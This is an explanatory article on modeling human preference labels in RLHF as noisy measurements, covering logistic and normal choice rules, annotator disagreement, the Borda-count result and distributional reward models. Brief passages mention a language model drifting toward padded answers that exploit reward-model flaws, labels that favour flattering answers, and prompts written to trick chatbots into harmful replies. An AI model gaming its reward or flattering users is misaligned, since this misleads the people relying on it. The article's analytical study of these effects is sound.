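# Formal models of human feedback as noisy measurements of target values

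## From a person's values to a recorded preference label

Developers train a large language model, a program that generates text, in stages. The first stage, pre-training, fits the model to a very large body of text so that it can predict how a passage continues. Later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant. In one of these, a person reads two of the model's answers to the same question and picks the one they think is better. The record of that pick is a preference label. The best-known technique that uses such labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

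Annotators, the people who supply the labels, have limited time, know some subjects better than others, and occasionally press the wrong button. A formal model of human feedback describes labeling under these conditions with a formula that gives the probability of each possible label, given the quality of the answers. Researchers can use this formula to work out how much the labels reveal about that quality and when the labels will favor the worse answer.

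### How developers collect labels and train on them

Developers use comparisons when they cannot write down what makes an answer good. A program can check a sum, but nobody has a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone. Some annotators write ideal answers for the model to imitate, but this is expensive. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method for statisticians, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one.

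An annotator starts with a prompt, the text a user might type, and two answers to it. The answers preferably come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models write differently and labels on an unrelated model's output are less useful. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest version November 2026) shows examples of how labeling interfaces vary. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, annotators used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint, so they had to favor one. Other interfaces allow a tie, or ask for a thumbs up or down on a single answer. Developers usually reduce a graded comparison to a binary record before training, with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", so much of this detail is lost. "Chosen" only means better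 than the other answer, and both may be wrong.

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Two models were asked whether they knew who the South African president is. One replied only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a current source. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more careful in tone. The binary label doesn't record which of these differences decided the choice.

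From a large number of such records a developer trains a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. It is often a copy of a language model with the final layer swapped for one that outputs a number. Training adjusts it until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. After that the reward model stands in for the annotators. The language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In symbols, the developer looks for the language model π that maximises

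average of r(x, y) − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref, the model at the start of this stage, and τ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Developers add this penalty because the scores are only estimates, and without it the language model can drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward model, such as padded or overblown ones that people judge to be poor. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It still depends on the same labels, so almost any analysis of how annotation works also applies to it, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026).

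### Human labels beside AI feedback and automatic checks

Developers now use two cheaper signals alongside human preference labels. In AI feedback, a language model replaces the annotator and picks the better answer. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for instance by running code against tests. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one AI preference costs less than a cent.

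People still supply preferences for the leading commercial models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, lists "preference selection" first among the tasks of the paid workers who help improve the company's models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists human-preference data as one part of the post-training dataset. Users may also contribute. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that a chat a user reports through a thumbs or feedback button can be used in training. None of these documents gives a quantity, and Lambert says the exact balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown.

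Some projects collect no new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes 75,815 prompts from a public preference dataset but does not train on the dataset's labels. Instead, it uses an existing open reward model to score the answers. This saves money, but it carries over any errors the reward model learned from its own training data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning without a reward model, and gives the noise of such models as the reason for avoiding one. Every prompt in its reinforcement learning data has an unambiguous automatic check instead.

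Automatic checks can only assess correctness that a program can verify. Liu and colleagues therefore regard them as a complement to human feedback, which remains necessary for helpfulness, tone and other matters that depend on context. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by ranking a model's answers first by verified correctness and then breaking ties with the score of a second model, of a kind that developers generally train on human preferences. This method consistently beat standard baselines. Developers most need human labels where no automatic check exists, which is also where errors in those labels are hardest to catch.

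### The chain from target value to judgment to label

In all these uses, developers read a preference label to learn which answer is better, much as a doctor reads a thermometer to learn about a fever. This is why we treat the label as a measurement, in which an imperfect process responds to a quantity of interest and produces a recorded result that can differ from that quantity.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, describes the process as a chain, U → H → Y. U is the target value, which is what the developer wants to learn from the labels, such as how good an answer is by a stated standard. (Cao has in mind what people truly want, which is one possible target among several.) H is the judgment, the evaluator's internal assessment, formed with limited information, time and skill. Y is the label, the recorded result, such as "A is better" or a score from 0 to 100. The whole process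 takes place in a context, S, which includes the prompt.

The learner, meaning whoever or whatever trains on the data, sees only the labels and their context. Target value and judgment are both latent variables, quantities that nobody observes directly and that one has to infer from their effects. Cao's chain also contains an assumption about how the stages connect, namely that the target value influences the label only by way of the judgment. For a given context this allows a simple calculation:

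P(label | target value) = Σ P(label | judgment) × P(judgment | target value)

where the sum runs over all the judgments the evaluator might form. So if a flaw in an answer never enters anyone's judgment, no care in the recording will bring it back, and a limit on either stage is a limit on the whole chain, which Cao expresses as a capacity in units of information.

One objection to treating feedback as measurement is that a preference, unlike a temperature, may not exist in any settled form until somebody asks for it. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert makes a version of this objection, arguing that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the interface frames the choice, and combine many different qualities into one number. The objection is strong when the question is which of two poems is better, but much weaker when the developer has fixed a standard that does not change with the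 annotator, such as whether a summary contains a factual error. The second case is easier to start with.

### A rule for noisy choices

To get numbers out of the chain, a feedback model has to state how often an evaluator picks the better answer. The most common choice is the logistic rule, which Bradley and Terry introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A) = σ(β × gap), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

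The preference gap is the value of A minus the value of B. The inverse temperature β measures how reliably the evaluator's choices follow this gap. At β = 0, the evaluator picks at random, whatever the gap. With a gap of 1, the evaluator picks A with probability 0.731 when β = 1 and 0.953 when β = 3. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator a separate β, with a larger β for people whose choices follow the underlying values more closely.

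The same rule lets a learner work backwards, from labels to values. The likelihood of a proposed set of values is the probability that the feedback model would assign to the labels actually on file if those values were the true ones. Training a reward model in the standard way means searching for the scores with the highest likelihood, which comes to maximising the average of

log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

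over all the recorded comparisons. This version of the rule has β = 1 and takes each label at face value. It contains no term for an evaluator who overlooks something, and none for a slip in the recording.

### Two summaries, worked through

An invented example shows what can happen when those terms are missing. An evaluator compares two summaries of the same article. Summary A is accurate and worth 1. Summary B contains an error and is worth 0, but it reads well and looks worth 2 to anyone who misses the error. The evaluator notices the error with probability 0.4 and chooses by the logistic rule with β = 1, applied to the values as they see them.

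| | Evaluator notices the error | Evaluator misses the error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this case | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Apparent value of A and of B | 1 and 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Apparent gap | +1 | −1 |
| Probability of judging A better | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Product of the two probabilities | 0.2924 | 0.1614 |

The last row adds up to 0.454, the probability that the judgment favours A.

Then comes the recording. Suppose that 5% of labels come out as the opposite of the judgment, through a mistaken click or a mix-up of left and right. This is the flip rate, ε = 0.05. A label for A can arise from a judgment for A that survives the recording, or from a judgment for B that gets flipped:

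0.95 × 0.454 + 0.05 × 0.546 = 0.458

The worse summary therefore wins 54.2% of the recorded comparisons. The flips moved the result very slightly in A's favour because symmetric flips pull every probability towards one half, and A's probability of winning was below one half.

Collecting more labels does not correct the error. If every label comes from a new, independent comparison, a majority of 101 labels favours B about 80% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 labels does so more than 99% of the time. If a learner fits the standard rule to 1,000 labels, of which 458 favour A, the maximum-likelihood gap is the one for which σ(gap) = 0.458, which is −0.17. The true gap is +1, so the learner has the sign wrong, and extra data will only narrow the uncertainty around the wrong number. Testing the fitted scores on new labels from the same source would not reveal the error, because those labels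 favour B just as often.

These labels contain both random error, which arises separately in each label, and systematic error, which many labels share. Averaging removes only the random error. If every evaluator in the example noticed the error in B, A would win 70.8% of the comparisons, and a majority of 101 labels would almost always favour it, even with choices as noisy as before and one label in twenty still flipped in recording. The random error shrinks A's lead, so the developer has to pay for more labels to detect it, but the two summaries are still ranked correctly.

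Whether a particular evaluator misses the error in B is also partly a matter of chance, and may be unpredictable. But every miss raises B's apparent value, so the misses do not cancel out and the result is systematically biased.

Real labels show errors of this second kind. In his chapter on preference data, Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists several, including a preference for long answers, a preference for answers that agree with or flatter the user, and prefix bias, in which the opening words of an answer count for too much. Elsewhere in the book, he gives the rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" while AI-generated preferences are "low-noise and high-bias", where noise corresponds to random error and bias to systematic error. This comparison may well be right, but the bias in human data is not negligible, and the usual remedy for noise can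 make matters worse. Discarding every label that disagreed with the majority in the two-summaries data would remove all the labels for A, about 62% of which came from evaluators who had noticed the error.

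## Deciding what the labels are meant to measure

Modeling the errors in a set of labels requires first choosing a target value. In the two-summaries example, the standard was accuracy, which made summary A better, so a label for B was a mistake. Real labeling tasks often have no such standard. An annotator who enjoys detail and always picks the longer answer reports their own taste correctly, and is wrong only if the developer wanted to learn something else.

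### One label under five targets

A developer could use labels to learn at least five things: what the annotator likes, what the annotator would favor after more thought and information, which answer better meets a written standard, some fact about the answers, or what a population values.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of disagreement in two public preference datasets, gives an example where it matters what the labels are meant to measure. A user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer is that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train an animal, and the other is a list of methods. Suppose an annotator picks the list.

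| Target value | When the label for the list is an error |
|---|---|
| The annotator's own liking | They liked the other answer better and misclicked |
| The annotator's considered view | They would change their mind after learning how animals respond to punishment |
| A written standard | The guidelines put avoiding harm ahead of following the request |
| A fact, such as which answer gives safer advice | The listed methods injure animals |
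| The values of a population | Only if they misreport their own view; the larger risk is an unrepresentative pool of annotators |

The same click can be correct in the first row of the table and wrong in the next three. The remedies also differ, since background reading might improve a considered view but would spoil a survey of what people currently think. A population target needs more detail than the table gives. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey paper, points out that survey answers shift with events and wording, so a developer has to state whose values the labels represent and under what conditions.

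### Extension, evidence and authority

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto approaches the same choice by distinguishing three accounts of the role annotators play, which call for different ways of handling disagreement.

On the extension account, annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. The designers can overrule any label they dislike. Disagreement among annotators counts as noise, so a majority vote is usually enough, and designers can test annotators against their own gold-standard labels and drop those who diverge too often. OpenAI worked largely this way on InstructGPT in 2022. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", and they screened applicants partly by agreement with their own labels, with a soft cut-off at 75%.

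On the evidence account, annotators know something the designers don't, and ignoring them would be irrational. How to handle a split among annotators depends on what the evidence is about. If it concerns a fact, Condorcet's jury theorem supports taking a majority vote. When annotators judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority is more reliable than any one of them. Five annotators who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 84% of the time. The two-summaries evaluators were right less than half the time, which is why extra labels made matters worse. If the evidence concerns what a community believes, the split is the result, and a developer who reduces a 70–30 split to a single majority label discards it. In that case, high agreement between annotators is no sign of quality. Coyne places Anthropic's early work under this account because the company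 let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement.

On the authority account, annotators have a right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public. Coyne calls them a "mini-legislature". A lone crowdworker doesn't have this right. The group has to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer probably has to consent to its decisions. Label quality then can't be judged by agreement with the designers or among annotators, and how to settle a split vote is a question of fairness. Majority rule is a common starting point, though some philosophers doubt it. The idea of labels as measurements fits this account least well, because a legislature's vote makes a decision rather than estimating one. The main thing labels can still estimate is how the rest of the public would have voted.

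Developers can't mix these accounts freely. Removing annotators who disagree with the designers ruins both a survey of community standards and a representative assembly. Coyne thinks evidence and authority combine best, as they do in a jury, whose verdict carries weight both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. Vague instructions can also mix the accounts by accident. OpenAI told annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left open whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. If annotators choose differently, their labels have different targets. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why agreement between annotators is often low.

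Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate qualities and treating each by the account that suits it. Whether a medication dose is correct calls for evidence about a fact, and whether a song lyric is offensive calls for evidence about a community. The model's tone falls under extension, since the designers can settle it. He uses authority for the question of whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. This is the most debatable of the four assignments, since he accepts that there is a fact about who won and bases his argument on the legitimacy of the decision to answer or refuse. Separate pipelines cost more, and somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts, but a single overall label already includes such a weighting implicitly.

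### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Much of the field treats what people prefer as if it were what they value. Smart and colleagues reviewed papers on value alignment in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026). Most of the papers did not define values, yet 90% treated values as measurable and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that a preference contains too little information to be what the labels measure. It ranks two options without showing why, and different reasons predict different later choices. On their account, people first evaluate the options in several respects, then weigh those respects against each other where they can, and only then form a preference and choose.

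Sometimes a person can't weigh one option against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. The person may find neither option better, yet not find them equally good. A reward model ranks them anyway, because it has to give each option a number. Preferences also change. A developer can deal with part of this by targeting the considered view, meaning what people would want if they knew more. That doesn't help when someone's values change, because the later preferences need not be better informed than the earlier ones.

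Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preference labels mostly don't record the annotator's own preferences. Developers ask annotators, who are usually not the users, how well an answer follows the instructions or which answer is less harmful. The label is a judgment of how good something is *of its kind*. Developers who ask such questions are already aiming at a standard, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want them to make it explicit. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be what a good assistant does, as agreed by the people it affects. Users' preferences can differ greatly from that standard. In the paper's example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories. A developer could count those answers perfectly and still not know whether the model should generate the stories.

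One reply is that human values have no source other than people. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue in *Human-AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight* that a value nobody holds is not a human value, even if people describe their values badly. A critic commenting on their post accepted this but doubted that better elicitation would help much, because people's conclusions depend on what they have read and how the argument is framed. The critic added that if an AI could predict a human committee's verdict, the committee would not need to meet. Bridgers answered that people would still have to check the prediction.

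The reply succeeds against anyone who would leave people out, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would not, since they treat elicited preferences as information about the target. Bridgers and colleagues also want to go beyond preference judgments to deliberation and expert review. Both positions allow for collecting comparisons, but neither supports treating a quick choice between two answers as a full account of what someone values. That treatment is even harder to defend if some labels reflect no real preference, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues.

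### Disagreement that is not error

Annotators often disagree. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets, MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. After setting aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference, they found opposing preferences in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

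They then read samples of the disputed pairs and classified the likely causes, allowing several per pair. Differences over length were a likely cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and ambiguous requests in about a fifth of each. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may miss or take less seriously than others, appeared in 14% and 24%, respectively. These percentages are rough because the researchers inferred the causes from the text and agreed with one another only moderately. Even so, they suggest that carelessness does not explain most of the disagreement.

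Vote counts alone cannot settle the matter for a particular pair. Suppose labels divide evenly between two answers. Everyone may be choosing at random, or two fixed camps may hold opposite views, or everyone may consider the answers tied and be guessing because the interface forces a choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous either/or labels look exactly the same in all three cases. An option to abstain would expose the ties. To separate the other two, a developer can ask the same people again and compare two rates:

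(disagreement between different people) − (disagreement of one person with themselves) = τ / 2

Here τ measures how much people's average answers differ, with the two choices coded as +1 and −1. If half the people always pick one option and the other half always pick the other, the rates are 50% and 0%, so τ is 1. If everyone chooses at random, both rates are 50%, so τ is 0.

A persistent disagreement can come from a repeated mistake. If half the annotators never notice the error in summary B, their repeated labels will look just like those of annotators with different values. Saravanan and colleagues therefore don't claim that every persistent disagreement deserves respect. The developer needs the target to decide which ones do.

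### Hidden context and the Borda count

Standard reward modeling mixes all these labels together. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyze what comes out. They define hidden context as anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is one example, and the question the annotator was answering is another. If z stands for the hidden context and u(A, z) for the value of answer A in that context, the pooled labels reveal only how often A beats B across contexts:

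p(A, B) = probability that u(A, z) > u(B, z)

with ties counting as half. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting the logistic rule to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. Each voter gives an option one point for every rival they place below it.

In this example, sixty percent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other forty percent rank them B, C, A. Everyone labels according to their ranking, and every pair of answers comes up equally often.

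| | Share preferring it to A | to B | to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A majority prefers A to B, and a majority prefers A to C, yet B has the highest score. This happens because maximum likelihood chooses scores so that each answer's predicted win rates, summed over its rivals, equal the same sum in the data. An answer with a larger total therefore needs a larger score. The fitted scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, so the model predicts that A beats B 42% of the time, although A wins 60% of the time in the labels.

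A would win if the data contained only A and B, so including C changes the result. The majority could also make A win by lying. If it claimed to rank C above B, the scores would become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who understand the system have a reason to misreport in this way.

Whether B is the wrong winner depends on what the labels are meant to measure. If they are votes on a fact, B is probably wrong, since A beats both rivals. If the target is average benefit, rankings cannot settle the question, because they leave out how much each person cares. In an example from the same paper, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose the information has a value of 10 for the 20% who need it and −1 for everyone else.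 Including it has an average value of +1.2, but 80% of the labels favor leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no method can always recover average value from comparisons of this kind. The standard method does recover the right order when hidden context adds the same sort of random variation to every answer.

The Borda result is also an idealization, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains. It requires unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score, whereas developers have a few labels per prompt and a network that must generalize. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that, when scores must be a weighted sum of an answer's features, the standard fit can rank one answer above another even if every annotator preferred the second, which a true Borda count never does.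 Developers can instead use the training objectives that An, Nakshbandi and Du design in *Differential Voting* (2026), which correspond to other voting methods, each with its own guarantees and failures.

### Scoring an answer with a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that reports a spread of possible values for each answer. They call this distributional preference learning. In one version the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability of a label for A becomes

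P(A) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of values. The spread represents hidden context, so it need not shrink as data accumulate.

They tested the method on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The training data given to the models did not include which criterion each annotator had used. With the mean-and-spread version, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the estimated variation in value when the model was trained on helpfulness labels alone, and 77% when it was trained on harmlessness labels alone. On the combined data the figure fell to 53%, so the method had detected the conflict.

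The researchers also used prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined labels preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of cases. The fixed-list version did so in 32.1% of cases when they ranked answers by average value, but in 13.4% when they ranked by the lowest 1% of each answer's distribution. With the second ranking, its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The improvement therefore came from the more cautious ranking rule, which uses the spread of each answer's distribution.

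A cautious rule does not always protect the people with the most at stake. In the Pell Grant example, if leaving the information out is worth 0 to everyone, the worst outcome of including it is −1, so a cautious rule leaves it out. But the same students can also be described by saying that, for low-income students, omission is worth −10 and inclusion is worth 0. The worst outcome of omission is then −10, so the rule includes the information. Every student would give the same label under both descriptions, so the developer cannot use comparisons to choose between them.

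In later tests by Zhang and colleagues, the original mean-and-spread method predicted individual labels with 53% accuracy on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, while standard reward models trained on the same data reached 65% to 68%. The method identified disputed pairs slightly better than chance, and the standard models did so slightly worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues improved the method by training on ties and on the strength of each preference, and by allowing an annotator's opinions of two similar answers to be correlated. Its accuracy then matched that of the standard models. Its detection of disputed pairs also improved, but only to 0.62 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

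Comparisons provide little information about spread, which is part of the difficulty. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted labels unchanged. In their experiments, the mean-and-spread model performed about as well as the standard one. When they added two coarse labels per answer, recording whether it cleared a low bar and a high bar, the accuracy of a model trained on MultiPref rose from 73% to between 78% and 82% on a public benchmark. But the doubling doesn't change which answer ranks higher, so some of this gain probably came from the extra information in the coarse labels, which other AI models had supplied.

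A mean and a spread also cannot show that annotators have split into two opposed groups. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that annotators' scores often form separate clusters, and describes a reward model that can predict a distribution with several peaks. The model predicted several peaks more often for answers that annotators disagreed about. This helps a developer see how annotators split, but a group who all missed the same error would also produce a peak.

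## Choosing a model of noisy comparison

The logistic rule is one of several ways to connect a preference gap to an evaluator's choices. Suppose an evaluator compares the same two answers many times and picks A in 75% of cases. The gap between the answers is 1.10 on the logistic scale, which most reward models use, and 0.67 on the older probit scale. The numbers differ because the scales use different units, and for ordinary pairs the choice of scale hardly matters. It matters more when gaps are large, and the assumptions behind both scales fail when two answers closely resemble each other.

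### Normal noise

The older scale comes from attempts to grade things like handwriting and children's drawings. The psychologist Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that one observer, comparing the same two specimens on different occasions, does not always pick the same one. He inferred that the perceived quality of a specimen fluctuates around a typical value. If v is the typical value and e is the fluctuation, the observer picks A whenever

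v_A + e_A > v_B + e_B

or, put differently, whenever e_B − e_A is smaller than the gap v_A − v_B. Thurstone defined his scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, with standard deviations s_A and s_B and correlation r. The difference between them is then normal too, which gives

P(A) = Φ( (v_A − v_B) / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2r × s_A × s_B) )

In this form the law has more unknowns than data, because each pair of specimens adds one choice rate and its own r. Thurstone therefore made a series of simplifications. If r is the same for every pair, five specimens are enough, since they yield ten choice rates for nine unknowns. If r is zero, the formula is the one in Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean-and-spread reward model. If the standard deviations are also equal, P(A) depends only on the gap, which is what most people mean by a Thurstone model. A 75% choice rate then means a gap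 of 0.67 standard deviations of the difference, or 0.95 standard deviations of a single answer's noise.

Thurstone knew that the correlation r might not be zero. An observer in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, which makes r positive. An unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse, which makes r negative. He also extended the law from one observer to a group, provided that the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Annotators fail this condition when some prefer longer answers and others prefer shorter ones.

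### Logistic noise

Bradley and Terry's logistic rule has an equivalent form, which gives each answer a strength w, a positive number:

P(A) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

A 75% choice rate means that A is three times as strong as B. Writing each strength as exp(βv) turns this back into σ(β × gap). With β = 1 the gap is the natural logarithm of 3, which is 1.10. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce extended the rule to sets of any size:

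P(A) = exp(βv_A) / Σ exp(βv)

where the sum runs over every option in the set. AI researchers often call this the Boltzmann rule, after the physicist whose formula for the energies of particles has the same form.

Standard reward modeling recovers these strengths if annotators choose this way. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, prove that the reward model with the lowest possible loss then scores each answer as the logarithm of its strength, plus a constant shared by all answers. In a simulation with about 33,000 comparisons between random numbers, the fitted scores closely matched the strengths that had generated the choices. Dumoulin and colleagues also give examples of models that end up badly tuned because annotators follow a different rule from the one the developer assumed.

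The logistic rule also follows from fluctuating perceptions if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, which statisticians use to describe the largest of many random values. If e has a standard Gumbel distribution, then exp(−(v + e)) behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random, at an average rate of exp(v) per minute. The answer with the highest perceived value, v + e, is the one whose alarm goes off first. If the alarms are independent, the chance that a given alarm goes off first is its share of the total rate, which is Luce's formula with β = 1. For other values of β, the noise is e/β, with a standard deviation of 1.28/β.

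The table shows the gap that each model infers from the same choice rate.

| Choice rate for A | Logistic gap (β = 1) | Normal gap (standard deviations of the difference) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.60 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.63 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.71 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 1.98 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 | 2.24 |

If the ratio were constant, the scales would differ only in their units. It is nearly constant up to a choice rate of about 90%, so developers can rarely tell the models apart from labels. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. The logistic model predicts that A beats C in 90% of comparisons, and the normal model predicts 91%. A developer who knew the first two rates exactly would still need nearly 3,000 comparisons of A with C before the difference between the predictions reached two standard errors.

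The logistic model allows for far more upsets than the normal model when the gap between two scores is large. If the models are rescaled so that both give the better answer a 75% chance of winning at the same gap, then at a gap where the logistic model gives the worse answer a 1 in 1,000 chance, the normal model gives it about 1 in 90,000. One misclick on such a pair therefore distorts the normal model's scores much more, because the label is very improbable under that model unless the two scores move closer together. This is a reason to prefer the logistic model for data that contain misclicks, unless the model used has a separate term for them.

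### Why the rule might be exponential

Deriving the formula from Gumbel noise gives little reason to believe it. Economists call any model in which people maximize value plus noise a random utility model, and if the noise is independent across options, only Gumbel noise leads to Luce's rule. Matějka and McKay (2015) remark in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that noise of that shape has no clear economic or psychological justification. Other arguments for the exponential rule start from the limits on an evaluator's time and effort.

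Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start from satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose we know only that an evaluator's choices are, on average, worth ε less than the best option. Many probability distributions fit this description. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out one, which maximizes −Σ p log p, because any other would assume knowledge we don't have. With the average value held fixed, this gives p proportional to exp(βv), where v is an option's value and β is the multiplier that enforces the constraint. If two answers are worth 1 and 0 and ε = 0.25, the evaluator picks the better one 75% of the time, so β ≈ 1.10.

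This argument justifies an observer's assumption only if the observer knows nothing else, so it doesn't apply to a developer who has noticed that annotators favor long answers. The same shortfall ε can also give different values of β. If the better answer is worth 4 instead of 1 and ε is still 0.25, β drops to 0.68.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, make the cost of thinking part of the decision itself. They give the example of an antelope facing a predator, which would be eaten before it had considered every escape route. In their model an agent has a default behavior p0, the probabilities with which it would choose before any deliberation. It then picks new probabilities p that maximize

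Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log( p(x) / p0(x) )

The first sum is the average value U of what the agent chooses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new behavior and the default, so 1/β is the price of moving away from the default. The solution is

p(x) = p0(x) × exp(βU(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0 the agent simply follows its default, and as β grows it approaches the best option. Ortega and Braun derive the logarithmic cost from a few assumptions, chiefly that costs add up over successive steps and that less probable states cost more to reach. A developer solves the same optimization problem in RLHF, with the reference model as the default and τ in place of 1/β.

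Luce's rule is the special case in which the default gives every option equal probability. Any other default biases the labels. Suppose an annotator would pick the longer answer 80% of the time without thinking, but the shorter answer is better by 1. With β = 1, the odds in favor of the shorter answer are 0.2 × 2.72 to 0.8, so the annotator picks it in only 40% of comparisons. The annotator picks it more than half the time only if β is above 1.39.

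Matějka and McKay go a step further and let the evaluator decide what to find out. Their evaluator has beliefs about how good each option might be, can investigate anything before choosing, and pays λ for each unit of information, measured by the expected drop in uncertainty. A rationally inattentive evaluator looks into a question only if the answer is worth its cost. The best strategy leads to these choice probabilities:

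P(A) = P0_A × exp(v_A / λ) / Σ P0_j × exp(v_j / λ)

Here 1/λ takes the place of β. The prior term P0_A is the probability of choosing A, averaged over all the values the evaluator considers possible. It follows from the evaluator's beliefs and the cost of information, whereas the modeler has to supply the default in Ortega and Braun's formula.

If the evaluator cannot tell the options apart before investigating, the prior terms are equal and Luce's rule holds exactly. Two unlabeled answers in random order come close to this, but anyone can see at a glance which is longer, and a reasonable belief about length can produce labels that exaggerate how much length matters. Suppose an evaluator believes, correctly, that the longer answer is better by 1 in 70% of pairs and the shorter answer is better by 1 in the rest. With λ = 1, the formula gives the longer answer a prior term of 0.93. When the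 shorter answer is better, the evaluator picks it 16% of the time, compared with 73% under the plain logistic rule. If information takes half as much effort to get (λ = 0.5), the 16% rises to 70%. If the evaluator were more than 73% sure that longer answers are better, reading would not be worth the effort at λ = 1, and they would always pick the longer one.

Matějka and McKay acknowledge that these results depend on the measure of cost, which they defend as proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions an evaluator would expect to ask. The measure suits their example of a firm interviewing job candidates better than it suits fact-checking, where the time needed to settle a claim can range from seconds to an hour.

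### What β can stand for

β can stand for quite different things. With random utility, it reflects how much the apparent value of an answer fluctuates. In rational inattention, it reflects how cheaply the evaluator can get information. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it in similar terms, as the energy an agent can spend on investigating which actions are good. Developers may also treat a low β as a sign of carelessness. The labels do not reveal which of these is right, and they don't even separate β from the preference gap, since only the product of the two enters the formula.

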